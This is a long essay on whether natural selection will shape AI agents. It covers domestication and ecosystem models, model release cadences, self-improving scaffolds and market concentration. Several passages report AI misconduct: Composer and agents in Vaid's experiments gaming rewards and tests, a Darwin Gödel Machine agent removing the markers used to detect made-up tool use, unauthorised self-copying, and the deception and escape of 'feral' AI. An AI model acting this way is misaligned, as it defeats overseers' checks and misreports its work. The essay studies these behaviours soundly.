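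They make this precise with Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space". Each axis stands for a feature of an evolving population, such as how accurately its members copy themselves or how far their success depends on their own traits rather than on luck. Typical Darwinian populations lie close together in one region, and marginal cases lie further away. For example, an empire may grow at its neighbours' expense without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses reproduce but do not vary.

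Boudry and Friederich place AI well away from the typical region:

| Feature | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mutation and recombination, without foresight | Largely engineers, who can partly predict what a change will do |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | From many sources, including rivals' products |
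| Control of reproduction | No one | People who decide which systems to develop, approve and release |

The source of variants illustrates the difference. When DNA is copied, about one letter in 100,000 is wrong before proofreading and repair. The few errors that remain produce the variation that natural selection acts on. Digital copying can be almost perfect, so copying errors may never matter much for AI. Boudry and Friederich criticise Hendrycks for not specifying whether new AI variants will come from copying errors or from designers.

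Boudry and Friederich consider control of reproduction the most important feature. Even if variants arise at random, an intelligent breeder who chooses among them moves the population in the direction the breeder wants. Biologists commonly call a population domesticated if humans decide which individuals reproduce. By that standard, the house cat is only partly domesticated, since most cats choose their own mates. AI systems were fully domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote. They note that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

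Domestication can reverse which traits selection favours. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or keep it from breeding, so meekness increases a dog's fitness. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to similarly weed out AI systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. They do not claim that domestication makes AI safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping complete control over their reproduction.

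Their main charge against Hendrycks is that his argument relies on a "semantic shift". He uses the minimal definition of natural selection to show that AI will undergo it, but he supports the claim that natural selection tends to produce selfishness with examples from the wild, where selection is blind, such as lions that kill other males' cubs. Dog breeding also meets the minimal definition, and it has made many dogs obedient.

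The charge is correct as far as it goes, because Lewontin's conditions alone do not imply selfishness. The meaning of "selfish" also shifts, since Hendrycks's definition covers even an AI that people would object to deleting merely because it is charming. By this definition, a cocker spaniel would be selfish. Boudry and Friederich consider it pointless to say that the spaniel's genes manipulate breeders with floppy ears when the breeders' own taste explains the ears.

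But Hendrycks also makes an argument that does not depend on definitions. He says competition may force developers to choose the same agents that blind selection would. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make a technology safer, as they say it did for aviation. They list profit, consumer satisfaction, regulation and safety protocols as criteria that may be unrelated or even opposed to those of blind selection. Profit is the doubtful item on this list, because developers who seek it may favour the same traits that blind selection would. For example, an agent that makes itself hard to replace may be more profitable for its developer and also spread further.

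### Unconscious selection

*Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes a passage in which Darwin divides selection by humans into two kinds. In methodical selection, a breeder sets out to change a breed according to a "preconceived idea". In unconscious selection, which falls between methodical and natural selection, people keep the individuals they value most and destroy the rest without intending to change the breed. For example, a farmer who eats the hens that lay worst and keeps the best may only want eggs this year. Over generations, this kind of selection greatly changes the breed.

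Darwin thought unconscious selection was very powerful. The comparison of editions at Darwin Online shows that in 1872 he added the word "unconscious" to a sentence about how the most distinct and useful domestic breeds were produced. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, he also thought natural selection was bound to operate even in an environment made by humans. For example, people harvesting early cereals gathered mainly the seeds that stayed on the stalk. When they replanted part of the harvest, they spread plants that held on to their seeds, whether or not they meant to. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* reports that archaeologists still disagree about how much of early domestication was intentional.

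| Kind of selection | Who decides what gets copied? | Does anyone intend the change in the population? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodical | People | Yes | A developer discards every version that lies in tests, so that later versions will be honest |
| Unconscious | People | No | Companies renew whichever agent costs least, and agents become more curt |
| Blind | No one | No | Programs copy themselves, and those that are hardest to delete become common |

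The spread of customer-service agent A is an example of unconscious selection. Each manager knew what they were buying and how it would affect their own costs, but the managers didn't foresee that nine in ten companies would end up with a curt agent, and nobody decided that this should happen.

Boudry and Friederich mention unconscious selection as a step in Darwin's explanation, but their argument is most convincing for methodical selection, in which people deliberately choose traits. Human control over reproduction guarantees that agents will have the traits people reward, but it guarantees nothing about traits people overlook or the combined effect of thousands of separate purchases. An analysis that considers only design would therefore be incomplete even if all AI remained domesticated, because it leaves out the traits buyers select for unintentionally.

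### Drexler's objection

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) questions whether selection acts on AI systems in the same way as on organisms. An organism that fails to maintain itself leaves no descendants, so over billions of years selection has tied every ability of living things to survival and reproduction. Drexler argues that in machine learning, selection acts on parameters (the weights of a model), architectures and training procedures according to how well they perform a task, and that nothing in the process rewards a system for its own persistence.

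Drexler points to several further differences. A failed organism contributes nothing to later generations, whereas even a useless intermediate state of a model in training provides information that guides the next adjustment. A single AI product may consist of dozens of models that each run briefly for one task and then stop, so it can be unclear which unit would count as the surviving individual. Developers can also copy, repair and update a system from outside, so it does not need a drive to do these things itself.

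These are good reasons not to expect AI to have a survival instinct by default, but they do not show that natural selection is absent. Selection can act on things that do not struggle or want anything, as it did on the prompts in the arithmetic market. It also acts on finished systems once customers choose among them. Drexler accepts that people deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes, and compares this to breeding domestic animals.

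Drexler worries that such breeding will work too well. *The Resource Frame*, a 2026 revision of the essay, describes its main concern as evolution toward "pleasing humans" with catastrophic consequences. Companies optimised social media algorithms for engagement, and they produced it, but in Drexler's view they also caused addiction and polarisation. This is close to unconscious selection, since the companies did not set out to polarise anyone.

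Drexler also allows an exception. A footnote in the original essay lists economic pressure on "AI/corporate entities" among the ways AI systems might acquire self-preserving behaviour, and adds "beware". If AI ran most of a company that had to make a profit to stay open, the AI and the company together would face something like an organism's struggle to survive. Competition would then supply the kind of selection that Drexler says is missing from training.

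### From breeding to an ecosystem

In an April 2026 PNAS paper, Müller and colleagues make nearly the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich. Their "breeder" scenarios correspond to domestication and their "ecosystem" scenarios to life in the wild. The main difference is that Müller and colleagues think AI may soon move from breeding to an ecosystem.

Müller and colleagues support this with examples from computing, which Boudry describes and disputes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Tierra, an early artificial-life experiment, was a small ecosystem in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody chose among them, and parasitic programs evolved. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent system, picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards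 an ecosystem because the agents improve their own ability to improve agents. Boudry replies that the system is still a breeding programme because success on tests written by humans largely determines which agents have offspring. That is correct by the usual criterion, which is who controls reproduction.

Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding AI will undermine the breeders' control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises the argument. Breeders of animals and plants selected traits such as a cow's milk yield, which did not affect their control over the animal. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people control other species largely because they have more of it. This overstates the contrast, since breeders also selected dogs for docility, which made them easier to control.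 Still, a more intelligent agent would be better at evading control if it ever tended to do so.

Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control, which shows that ability does not automatically bring a desire to dominate. But chess skill is useless outside chess, while an agent that can write software and manage servers has the skills it would need to copy itself. The comparison therefore supports Boudry on what AI systems will want more than on what they will be able to do.

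When anyone can download and modify a model, Müller and colleagues write, the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for virality and a criminal for offensive ability. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties and dog breeds through many separate, often unconscious decisions, and the breeds diverged because the farmers' tastes differed. By the same reasoning, having many selectors with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one dangerous type.

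In his reply, Boudry shows that decentralised selection need not be blind, but he concedes that much of it may be unconscious. Whether such selection produces diversity depends on whether the selectors want different things. Dog breeders wanted different kinds of dogs, but companies choosing AI agents may all want cheaper labour.

Incomplete attempts at control can also speed up the transition to an ecosystem. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and so favour the resistant ones. Suppose people delete 99% of an agent's unauthorised copies in each round, and the survivors then multiply until the total returns to its former level. If one copy in a thousand initially belongs to a variant that escapes deletion half the time, that variant will make up 5% of the copies after one round, 71% after two and 99% after three. Boudry accepts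 this point and thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice, leading to an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry responded to the April paper in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), in the longer essay about multiplying brooms, and in a short PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. In the commentary, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but did not agree that it was close. Müller and colleagues published their reply in July.

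They argued that even breeding under full human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour (their "phenotype"), and tests of behaviour can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that domestication has always relied on judging by phenotype. For thousands of years, breeders chose dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes.

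The history of breeding is less reassuring than Boudry suggests. Boudry and Friederich mention that domesticated crops, including potatoes, sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active. Deliberate selection cannot remove a trait that the selector does not see. The problem is worse for AI because an agent can be copied many times and every copy has the same fault, whereas a breeder who overlooks a fault in one dog has only one faulty dog. If an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the fault. If customers then give copies of the agent a million tasks a day, there will be about ten disastrous failures a day.

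The two sides also disagreed about deception. Boudry and Friederich objected that an agent that works out what its developers are selecting for and hides its real motives must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. For deception to evolve through Darwinian selection, each generation would have to be slightly more deceptive than the last without the developers reacting. Müller and colleagues replied that it does not matter whether deception comes from evolution or training, because either way it gives an AI system leverage over people.

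In the rejoinder, Boudry denied that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth's false markings help its genes spread, whereas in Boudry's view a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. That is doubtful as a general claim. If an agent reports unfinished work as finished, and customers therefore renew it more often than they renew an honest rival, its deception helps it spread. Like the moth, the agent needs no motive for this. Boudry's better point is that developers who notice deception try to train it away, which lowers the fitness of the kinds they can detect.

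Müller and colleagues noted that current AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation, although evolution did not give them this ability. To form an ecosystem, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and keep running long enough for some to outlast others. Even then, selection might not be blind, because, as Boudry and Friederich point out, sufficiently intelligent systems could plan their own evolution and become breeders themselves. But unauthorised copying weakens the claim that humans fully control the reproduction of AI, and the comparison with domestication depends on that claim.

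The remaining disagreement was about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues wanted policy to address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objected that this counts a technology's dangers but not the benefits lost by restricting it, though he conceded that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents.

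### What would the developer choose without rivals?

Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but warn that it will be hard to use in governance without measurable thresholds. The distinction also leaves Hendrycks's question open, because a developer can have full control over an agent's reproduction and still have little choice about which agent to reproduce. One way to tell whether a choice was forced is to ask whether the developer would have chosen differently without rivals. If so, competition determined the choice, and the developer's values are a poor guide to which agents will spread. Otherwise, the developer is acting more like an independent breeder.

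Suppose a developer has two finished agents and can release only one. One agent is safer, while the other sells 10% more in a market with rivals. Without rivals the gap would probably be smaller, since customers who disliked the safer agent could not go elsewhere. Say it would be 2%. The outcome then depends on how much the developer is willing to lose in sales for the sake of safety:

| Sales the developer would give up | Choice without rivals | Choice with rivals | What explains the choice |
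|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Better-selling agent | Better-selling agent | The developer's priorities |
| 5% | Safer agent | Better-selling agent | Competition |
| 15% | Safer agent | Safer agent | The developer's priorities |

Hendrycks's argument applies to the developer who would give up 5%. This developer would release the safer agent if competition did not prevent it. A developer who would give up only 1% would release the less safe agent with or without competition, so easing competition would not help, and rivals are not to blame for the decision.

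Competition can also favor safer agents. If customers compare safety records, the safer agent may sell better with rivals than without them. Even a developer who cares little about safety would then release it. The test shows only whether competition changed the choice, so the direction of the change has to be established separately.

A developer who would give up 15% passes the test but may not change what most people use. Suppose a rival sells the less safe agent, and the two agents start with equal shares of the market. If the rival's 10% advantage is a single gain, the safer agent's share falls to 48%. If the ratio of the rival's share to the safer agent's grows by 10% every quarter, because higher sales pay for better models and more advertising, the safer agent falls to 32% after two years and 13% after five. Most people then use the less safe agent, even though the developer selected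 deliberately throughout.

To explain that result, we have to ask the same question about the customers. A hospital might buy the less safe agent because its managers prefer it, or because competing hospitals have used it to cut their prices. In the second case, the selection comes from competition among the customers, even if the developers are under no pressure.

The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe the same developer with and without rivals. Records of why a company made a decision would help, as would comparing its choices before and after a competitor entered the market. Removing the rivals would also change more than the choice between two agents, because investors might never have funded either agent without that competition.

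The test can also miss the effects of past competition. Suppose five of ten developers would choose the safer agent if they had no rivals, and competition drives those five out of business. The other five would choose the better-selling agent even without rivals, so under the test, their choices would be attributed to their own priorities, even though competition determined which developers were left to choose. An investigator could discover this only by including the companies that failed.

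## How fast do AI agents adapt?

Hendrycks's first condition for weak selection is that agents adapt slowly. Whether they do depends on which part of an agent one measures. A developer can replace the model, train it further, or edit the prompts, memory and tools around it. An agent can also pick up a new habit by reading another agent's work. In 2026, the timescales of these changes ranged from about two months down to a single round of work.

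### New models

The leading developers now release a new model about every two months. The OpenAI dates below come from endoflife.date, an independent site that tracks software lifetimes. The Anthropic dates are inferred from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which gives the earliest date the company may retire each model. These retirement dates seem to fall exactly one year after release.

| OpenAI model | Released in 2026 | Days since previous | Anthropic model | Released in 2026 | Days since previous |
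|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | | Opus 4.6 | 5 February | |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 | Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 77 | Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 |
| GPT-6 | 3 September | 56 | Opus 5 | 24 July | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 | 29 September | 26 | Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 60 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 49 | | | |

The average gap between model releases is 51 days for OpenAI and 57 for Anthropic. Some of these releases may be older models with more training, so new base models, which a developer trains from scratch, probably arrive less often.

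Developers also retire models sooner than they used to. Counting from the date in each model's name, Claude Opus 3 lasted 22 months before Anthropic retired it, Opus 4 lasted 13 and Opus 4.1 lasted 12. GPT-4 lasted 43 months, while OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Requests to a retired model fail, so customers have to switch even if they prefer the old one. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Both companies recommend one of their own newer models as the replacement, which keeps customers in the same lineage unless they decide to try a rival.

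The same weights can stay in use longer in one setting than in another. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. It removed the model from ChatGPT four months later, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but companies that build their own agents on GPT-5.1 can keep using it until April 2027.

### Further training

Developers can also keep training a model after releasing it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor does this with its agent Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and tests the result before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Composer could change more than 200 times between two OpenAI releases. In one comparison, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by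 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to game its rewards. Cursor at first threw out training examples in which the agent had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor noticed and corrected both problems.

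Training produced these tricks without selection among rival agents. Selection occurs when Cursor rejects a new version that does worse on its tests, and again if the changes affect how many programmers use Composer.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

The code, prompts, memory and tools around a model make up its scaffold. People can edit a scaffold without retraining the model, but there are few figures on how often companies do so. The best-documented cases are research systems in which agents edit their own scaffolds. Live-SWE-Agent, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its tools while working on a software problem. The agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) rewrite their own code but cannot change the procedure that chooses which agents become parents. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates a potential parent by the success of all its descendants.

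*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest timings. The paper's system, AIDE², improves a research agent that improves programs. An outer agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 proposes a change to the research agent's code. The modified research agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, then works through a set of AI research tasks on a fixed budget. AIDE² keeps the change only if the resulting solutions beat those of the best agent so far on data that the research agent never sees. The weights of both models stay fixed.

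AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days and kept seven, about one every 27 hours. The best agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that engineers had developed over two years. At that pace, the system would keep about 45 rewrites between two OpenAI releases. The pace might not continue, since two of the seven improvements came in the first six attempts and none came in the last 14. Two other runs kept only two and four rewrites.

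AIDE² automates deliberate selection, with people writing the criterion and a program applying it. Only the best agent so far has offspring, so a rewrite that gets a high grade by chance becomes the parent of every new version until one scores higher.

The selected agents also became less prone to reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. In a separate set of 38 programming cases, the number with reward hacking fell from 21 (55%) to 12 (32%). Srikanth and colleagues did not select for this directly, but they graded agents on hidden data, so an agent gained little by gaming the score it could see. It is unclear which of the rewrites reduced the reward hacking.

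Self-improvement would speed up if better agents were also better at improving agents. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision levels off unless the set of changes an agent can reach keeps growing, and suggests that rewriting the scaffold might enlarge that set while the model stays frozen. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether improvement speeds up when one of the improved agents proposes the rewrites. Its final grade averaged 0.780 over three runs of 50 steps, compared with 0.782 for the agent built by engineers. The improved agent seemed to reach that level in about half as many steps, but the researchers considered the result inconclusive.

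According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so they don't require anyone to examine edits made to an agent's scaffold between assessments.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also change its behaviour during a job because of what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6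 Luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

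Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. The rate of cheating fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats still cheated.

To see how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

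These experiments show both imitation and selection. The selection was among practices rather than agents or models, because no agent multiplied or died out and every agent in a network ran on the same model. Submissions varied, later submissions resembled the ones that agents had seen, and agents imitated cheating more than honesty. This meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection among ways of doing the task, with imitation as the means of copying. In the networks with silent honest agents, the ratio of cheating to honest submissions grew by about 50% per round.

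Copying does not explain all of that growth. Each of Vaid's networks had one planted cheater and 191 other agents. At most six of those others (3%) were next to the cheater, but 11% cheated at the start, so most of them cannot have copied it. A likely reason is that they had seen honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. Just learning that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests also led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they worked alone, with nobody to copy. In Price's equation, cheating that agents invent for themselves belongs in the transmission term.

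The practice also did not last long. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Vaid notes that it is an open question whether cheating would persist if it entered a shared memory or a training set.

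*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) found that ideas can outlast a conversation if agents write them into their memory files. The researchers bred such ideas by having a language model rewrite a pool of prompts over several generations and scoring each prompt by how well its idea spread among other agents. One of the resulting prompts got a team of coding agents to start a whale conservation project. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, and agents with a brief warning in their instructions were almost immune. Ideas can therefore evolve among agents whose weights never change, though for now they seem fairly easy to stop.

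### Learning compared with selection

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, models how quickly a population adapts through selection alone, and how much faster it adapts with learning and deliberate search.

Every member of a lineage chooses action a with probability f and action b otherwise. In each generation, the environment favours a with probability p. Members that chose the favoured action all leave the same number of successors, and the others leave none. Because everyone faces the same environment at once, a lineage that always chose a would die out the first time the environment favoured b. In the long run a lineage grows fastest if f equals p. The growth it loses by behaving differently is its growth regret:

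growth regret = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Growth regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose option a succeeds with probability 0.8, but a lineage chooses it only half the time. The lineage's growth regret is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19 in log growth per generation. A lineage that chose option a 80% of the time would grow about 21% faster per generation and would typically be about seven times as large after ten generations.

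The exact formula holds only if members that choose wrongly leave no successors. If they left even a quarter as many as the others, the best behaviour in this example would be to choose *a* every time. Customers do not usually abandon every agent that fails once, so the numbers are best treated as illustrations.

Lo and Zhao then suppose that the environment changes and p moves from 0.4 to 0.6. One member in 10,000 already behaves in the new optimal way, while the rest still follow the old one. The population can adapt in three ways:

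| Mechanism | What changes | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Generations to reduce regret by 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Only how common each lineage is | 2Δ = 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Members also learn, and pass on what they learn | −2 ln(1 − λ) = 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Members also try variants of themselves and keep the best | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G = 0.82 | 6.2 |

Here Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment, λ is the fraction of the remaining gap that learning closes in each generation (10% in this example), and G is the average gain from search. The first two rates are similar, but selection alone takes much longer because the adapted lineage is so rare at first. If no agent had the right behaviour initially, selection alone would never produce it.

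The ranking holds in the long run only if learning is effective enough:

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In this example, learning must close more than 7.8% of the gap in each generation. If it closed only 1%, the population would need 223 generations, more than if nobody learned. Slow learning erodes the better lineage's advantage, so selection weakens before the rest of the population has caught up. The threshold also rises with the size of the error. In the earlier case, where p was 0.8 and f was 0.5, learning would have to close more than 17.5% of the gap.

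Trying more variants per generation always speeds up adaptation, but each additional variant helps less. The 6.2 generations in the table assume one variant per generation, and trying ten reduces this to 3.9. A single variant in this example can close at most half the gap, so even an unlimited number per generation would only about double the long-run rate of adaptation. If each variant takes resources to try, it is better to try fewer on harder problems, where each attempt achieves less.

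The model overestimates how fast search works because it assumes that every variant moves in the right direction, whereas AIDE² discarded 92 of its 99 rewrites. But the model measures speed per generation, and generations are often shorter in learning and search than in selection. At one generation per OpenAI release, 145 generations would take 20 years. At the rate AIDE² accepted rewrites, 6.2 generations would take a week.

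### Adapting to the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also prove that when search and learning aim at the wrong behaviour, the agent approaches it as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. Its score keeps improving, but its true growth regret never falls to zero.

Suppose the best behaviour is 0.8 and an agent starts at 0.5, with a regret of 0.19. If the evaluator rewards 0.7, the agent's regret falls to 0.026 and stays there, but if the evaluator rewards 0.3, its regret rises to 0.53 even though its score improves. Similarly, one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score by removing the markers that its evaluators used to detect made-up tool use.

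The population can still recover if another lineage already behaves correctly, because that lineage will outgrow the mistaken one. Selection takes longer to remove smaller errors. With a target of 0.3, the correct lineage would need about 17 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. With a target of 0.7, where the error is smaller, it would need about 360.

In the model, the correct behaviour is defined as the one that spreads fastest, so this correction helps people only if the agents that spread fastest are also the ones people want. If agents that hide their failures are renewed more often, selection would work against a lineage that a developer had trained to be honest.

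### Is slow adaptation necessary for weak selection?

AI agents no longer adapt slowly by calendar time. AIDE² proposes one rewrite every two hours, which is still far slower than Hendrycks imagined. But few people would call a new model every two months or a new version of Composer every five hours slow. It would therefore be hard to argue that selection is weak because agents adapt slowly.

Fast change can erase the differences that selection needs. In Lo and Zhao's example, selection alone adapts the population by raising the better lineage from one in 10,000 members to almost all of them. With learning, the population adapts more than six times as fast, but the better lineage typically ends up at only about one in 6,500. It loses its advantage once the other lineage learns to behave the same way.

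Training weakens selection among agents only if it moves all lineages towards the same behaviour. Developers who train their agents on different goals could make them differ more, which would give selection more variation to act on. If one developer trains for customers' approval and another for accuracy, faster training will make their agents differ sooner.

Fast redesign also shortens the generations, because customers can choose again at each release. Suppose two developers split the market evenly, and the ratio of one's share to the other's rises 10% with each release. After a year with seven releases, the leading developer would have 66% of the market. This assumes that its advantage survives each redesign. If the lead passes back and forth, frequent releases may cause a lot of switching without changing either developer's share much.

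Selection can stay weak even while agents change every few hours, if the changes make them more alike in the traits that affect how they spread. Whether changes have this effect is a better test of the strength of selection than how fast they happen.

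## How much do AI agents differ from one another?

Hendrycks's second condition for weak selection is that there are few distinct kinds of agent. To check this, we have to decide what makes two agents different. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. They want to count agents by their goals, because a legal penalty deters an agent only if it falls on whatever has the goals. Natural selection depends on whether agents differ in traits that affect how they spread, and whether their copies keep those differences.

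### Counting kinds of agent

If a company runs ten thousand instances of one model with the same prompt, their answers will still vary, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. But a copy of an instance that happens to be unusually helpful will be no more helpful than a copy of any other. Because these differences aren't inherited, selection can't act on them, and the ten thousand agents count as one type.

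Agents that run on the same model can also be of many types. In the arithmetic market, all twenty agents ran on one model, yet selection among their prompts was strong. Memory can also create differences, because instances that keep notes on their work will gradually diverge. Whether these differences last depends on what people copy. Arbel and colleagues point out that a developer may copy only the weights, the weights and the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. Copying only the weights loses every difference in prompts and memories.

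A simple count of types is misleading when some are much more common than others. Ecologists therefore use an effective number, which is the number of equally common types that would be just as diverse. One version is:

effective number = 1 / (sum of squared shares)

If one agent has 91% of the market and nine others have 1% each, there are ten types, but the effective number is 1.2. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) describes a family of such measures, which differ in how much weight they give to rare types. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses one that gives rare types slightly more weight, which would make the effective number here 1.6.

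An effective number does not measure how different the types are. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) adapts a measure from robot swarms that reflects both the number of behavioural groups and the distance between them. For selection on a single trait, the trait's variance, as used in Price's equation, is enough. The two equally common customer-service agents, with conversations of 240 and 300 seconds, have a variance of 900. Twenty equally common agents spread evenly between 265 and 275 seconds have a variance of about 9. If conversation length affected fitness equally in both markets, selection would change the average length about a hundred times faster in the market with two agents.

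### Hendrycks's reasons to expect variety

Hendrycks expects AIs to improve gradually at particular tasks, so many useful systems will exist before any one could dominate. Different owners will want different things. Individuals will adapt an assistant to their own needs, armies will build systems for defence, and companies will want agents that make money. A group of specialists can also do better than a uniform group, just as an army needs nurses and technicians as well as soldiers.

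Hendrycks adds that variety makes a population more resilient. Farmers plant several varieties of seed so that one disease cannot destroy the whole crop. A farmer gets the full benefit of this variety because he owns the whole field, but a company that picks an unusual agent bears all the drawbacks of that choice and shares the benefit with everyone else. Resilience therefore gives individual buyers a weaker reason than specialisation does to choose different agents.

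The last reason is accuracy, since a group of varied AIs can outperform any one of them, but only if they make different mistakes.

### How concentrated is the use of models?

OpenRouter is a service through which customers can use more than 400 models from many developers. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, report how concentrated its traffic is, using an index that economists calculate by adding up squared percentage shares. Dividing 10,000 by this index gives the effective number:

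| Measure and date | Effective number of models | Effective number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, January 2024 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| Tokens, April 2026 | 30 | 9.0 |
| Spending, January 2024 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Spending, April 2026 | 10.4 | 2.9 |

Customers now spread their tokens over many more models, but their spending is as concentrated as if three developers shared it equally. Developers also keep their positions longer than models do. On average, 35% of the ten leading models by tokens stayed in the top ten over twelve weeks, compared with 85% of the leading developers. A trait that a developer passes from each model to the next can therefore persist even as individual models are replaced.

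Few companies seem to mix models to improve accuracy. Only 36% of applications on OpenRouter use two or more models. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens, and its customers probably use a wider range of models than most, since a company that wants only one developer's models can buy them directly.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, whose weights anyone can download. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Concentration then fell as thousands of users adapted image generators to their own tastes, but rose again in 2025 with the success of the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen.

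The measured variety among AI agents depends on whether a download is credited to the model's original developer or to an organisation that repackaged the model, for example by compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Repackagers had more than 22% of recent downloads. Crediting them may cause one developer's model to be counted as several types. Counting it as one type is probably more accurate for most behavioural traits, because people compress a model to make it cheaper to run, not to change how it behaves.

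Leading open models can also disappear quickly. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Meta's Llama models' share of tokens on the platforms that run open models fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. *State of AI* (2026) found that by late 2025 open-model use on OpenRouter had spread over five to seven models, none with more than a quarter of the tokens.

### Do different models behave differently?

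Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. If this pattern holds, models will become more alike as they improve.

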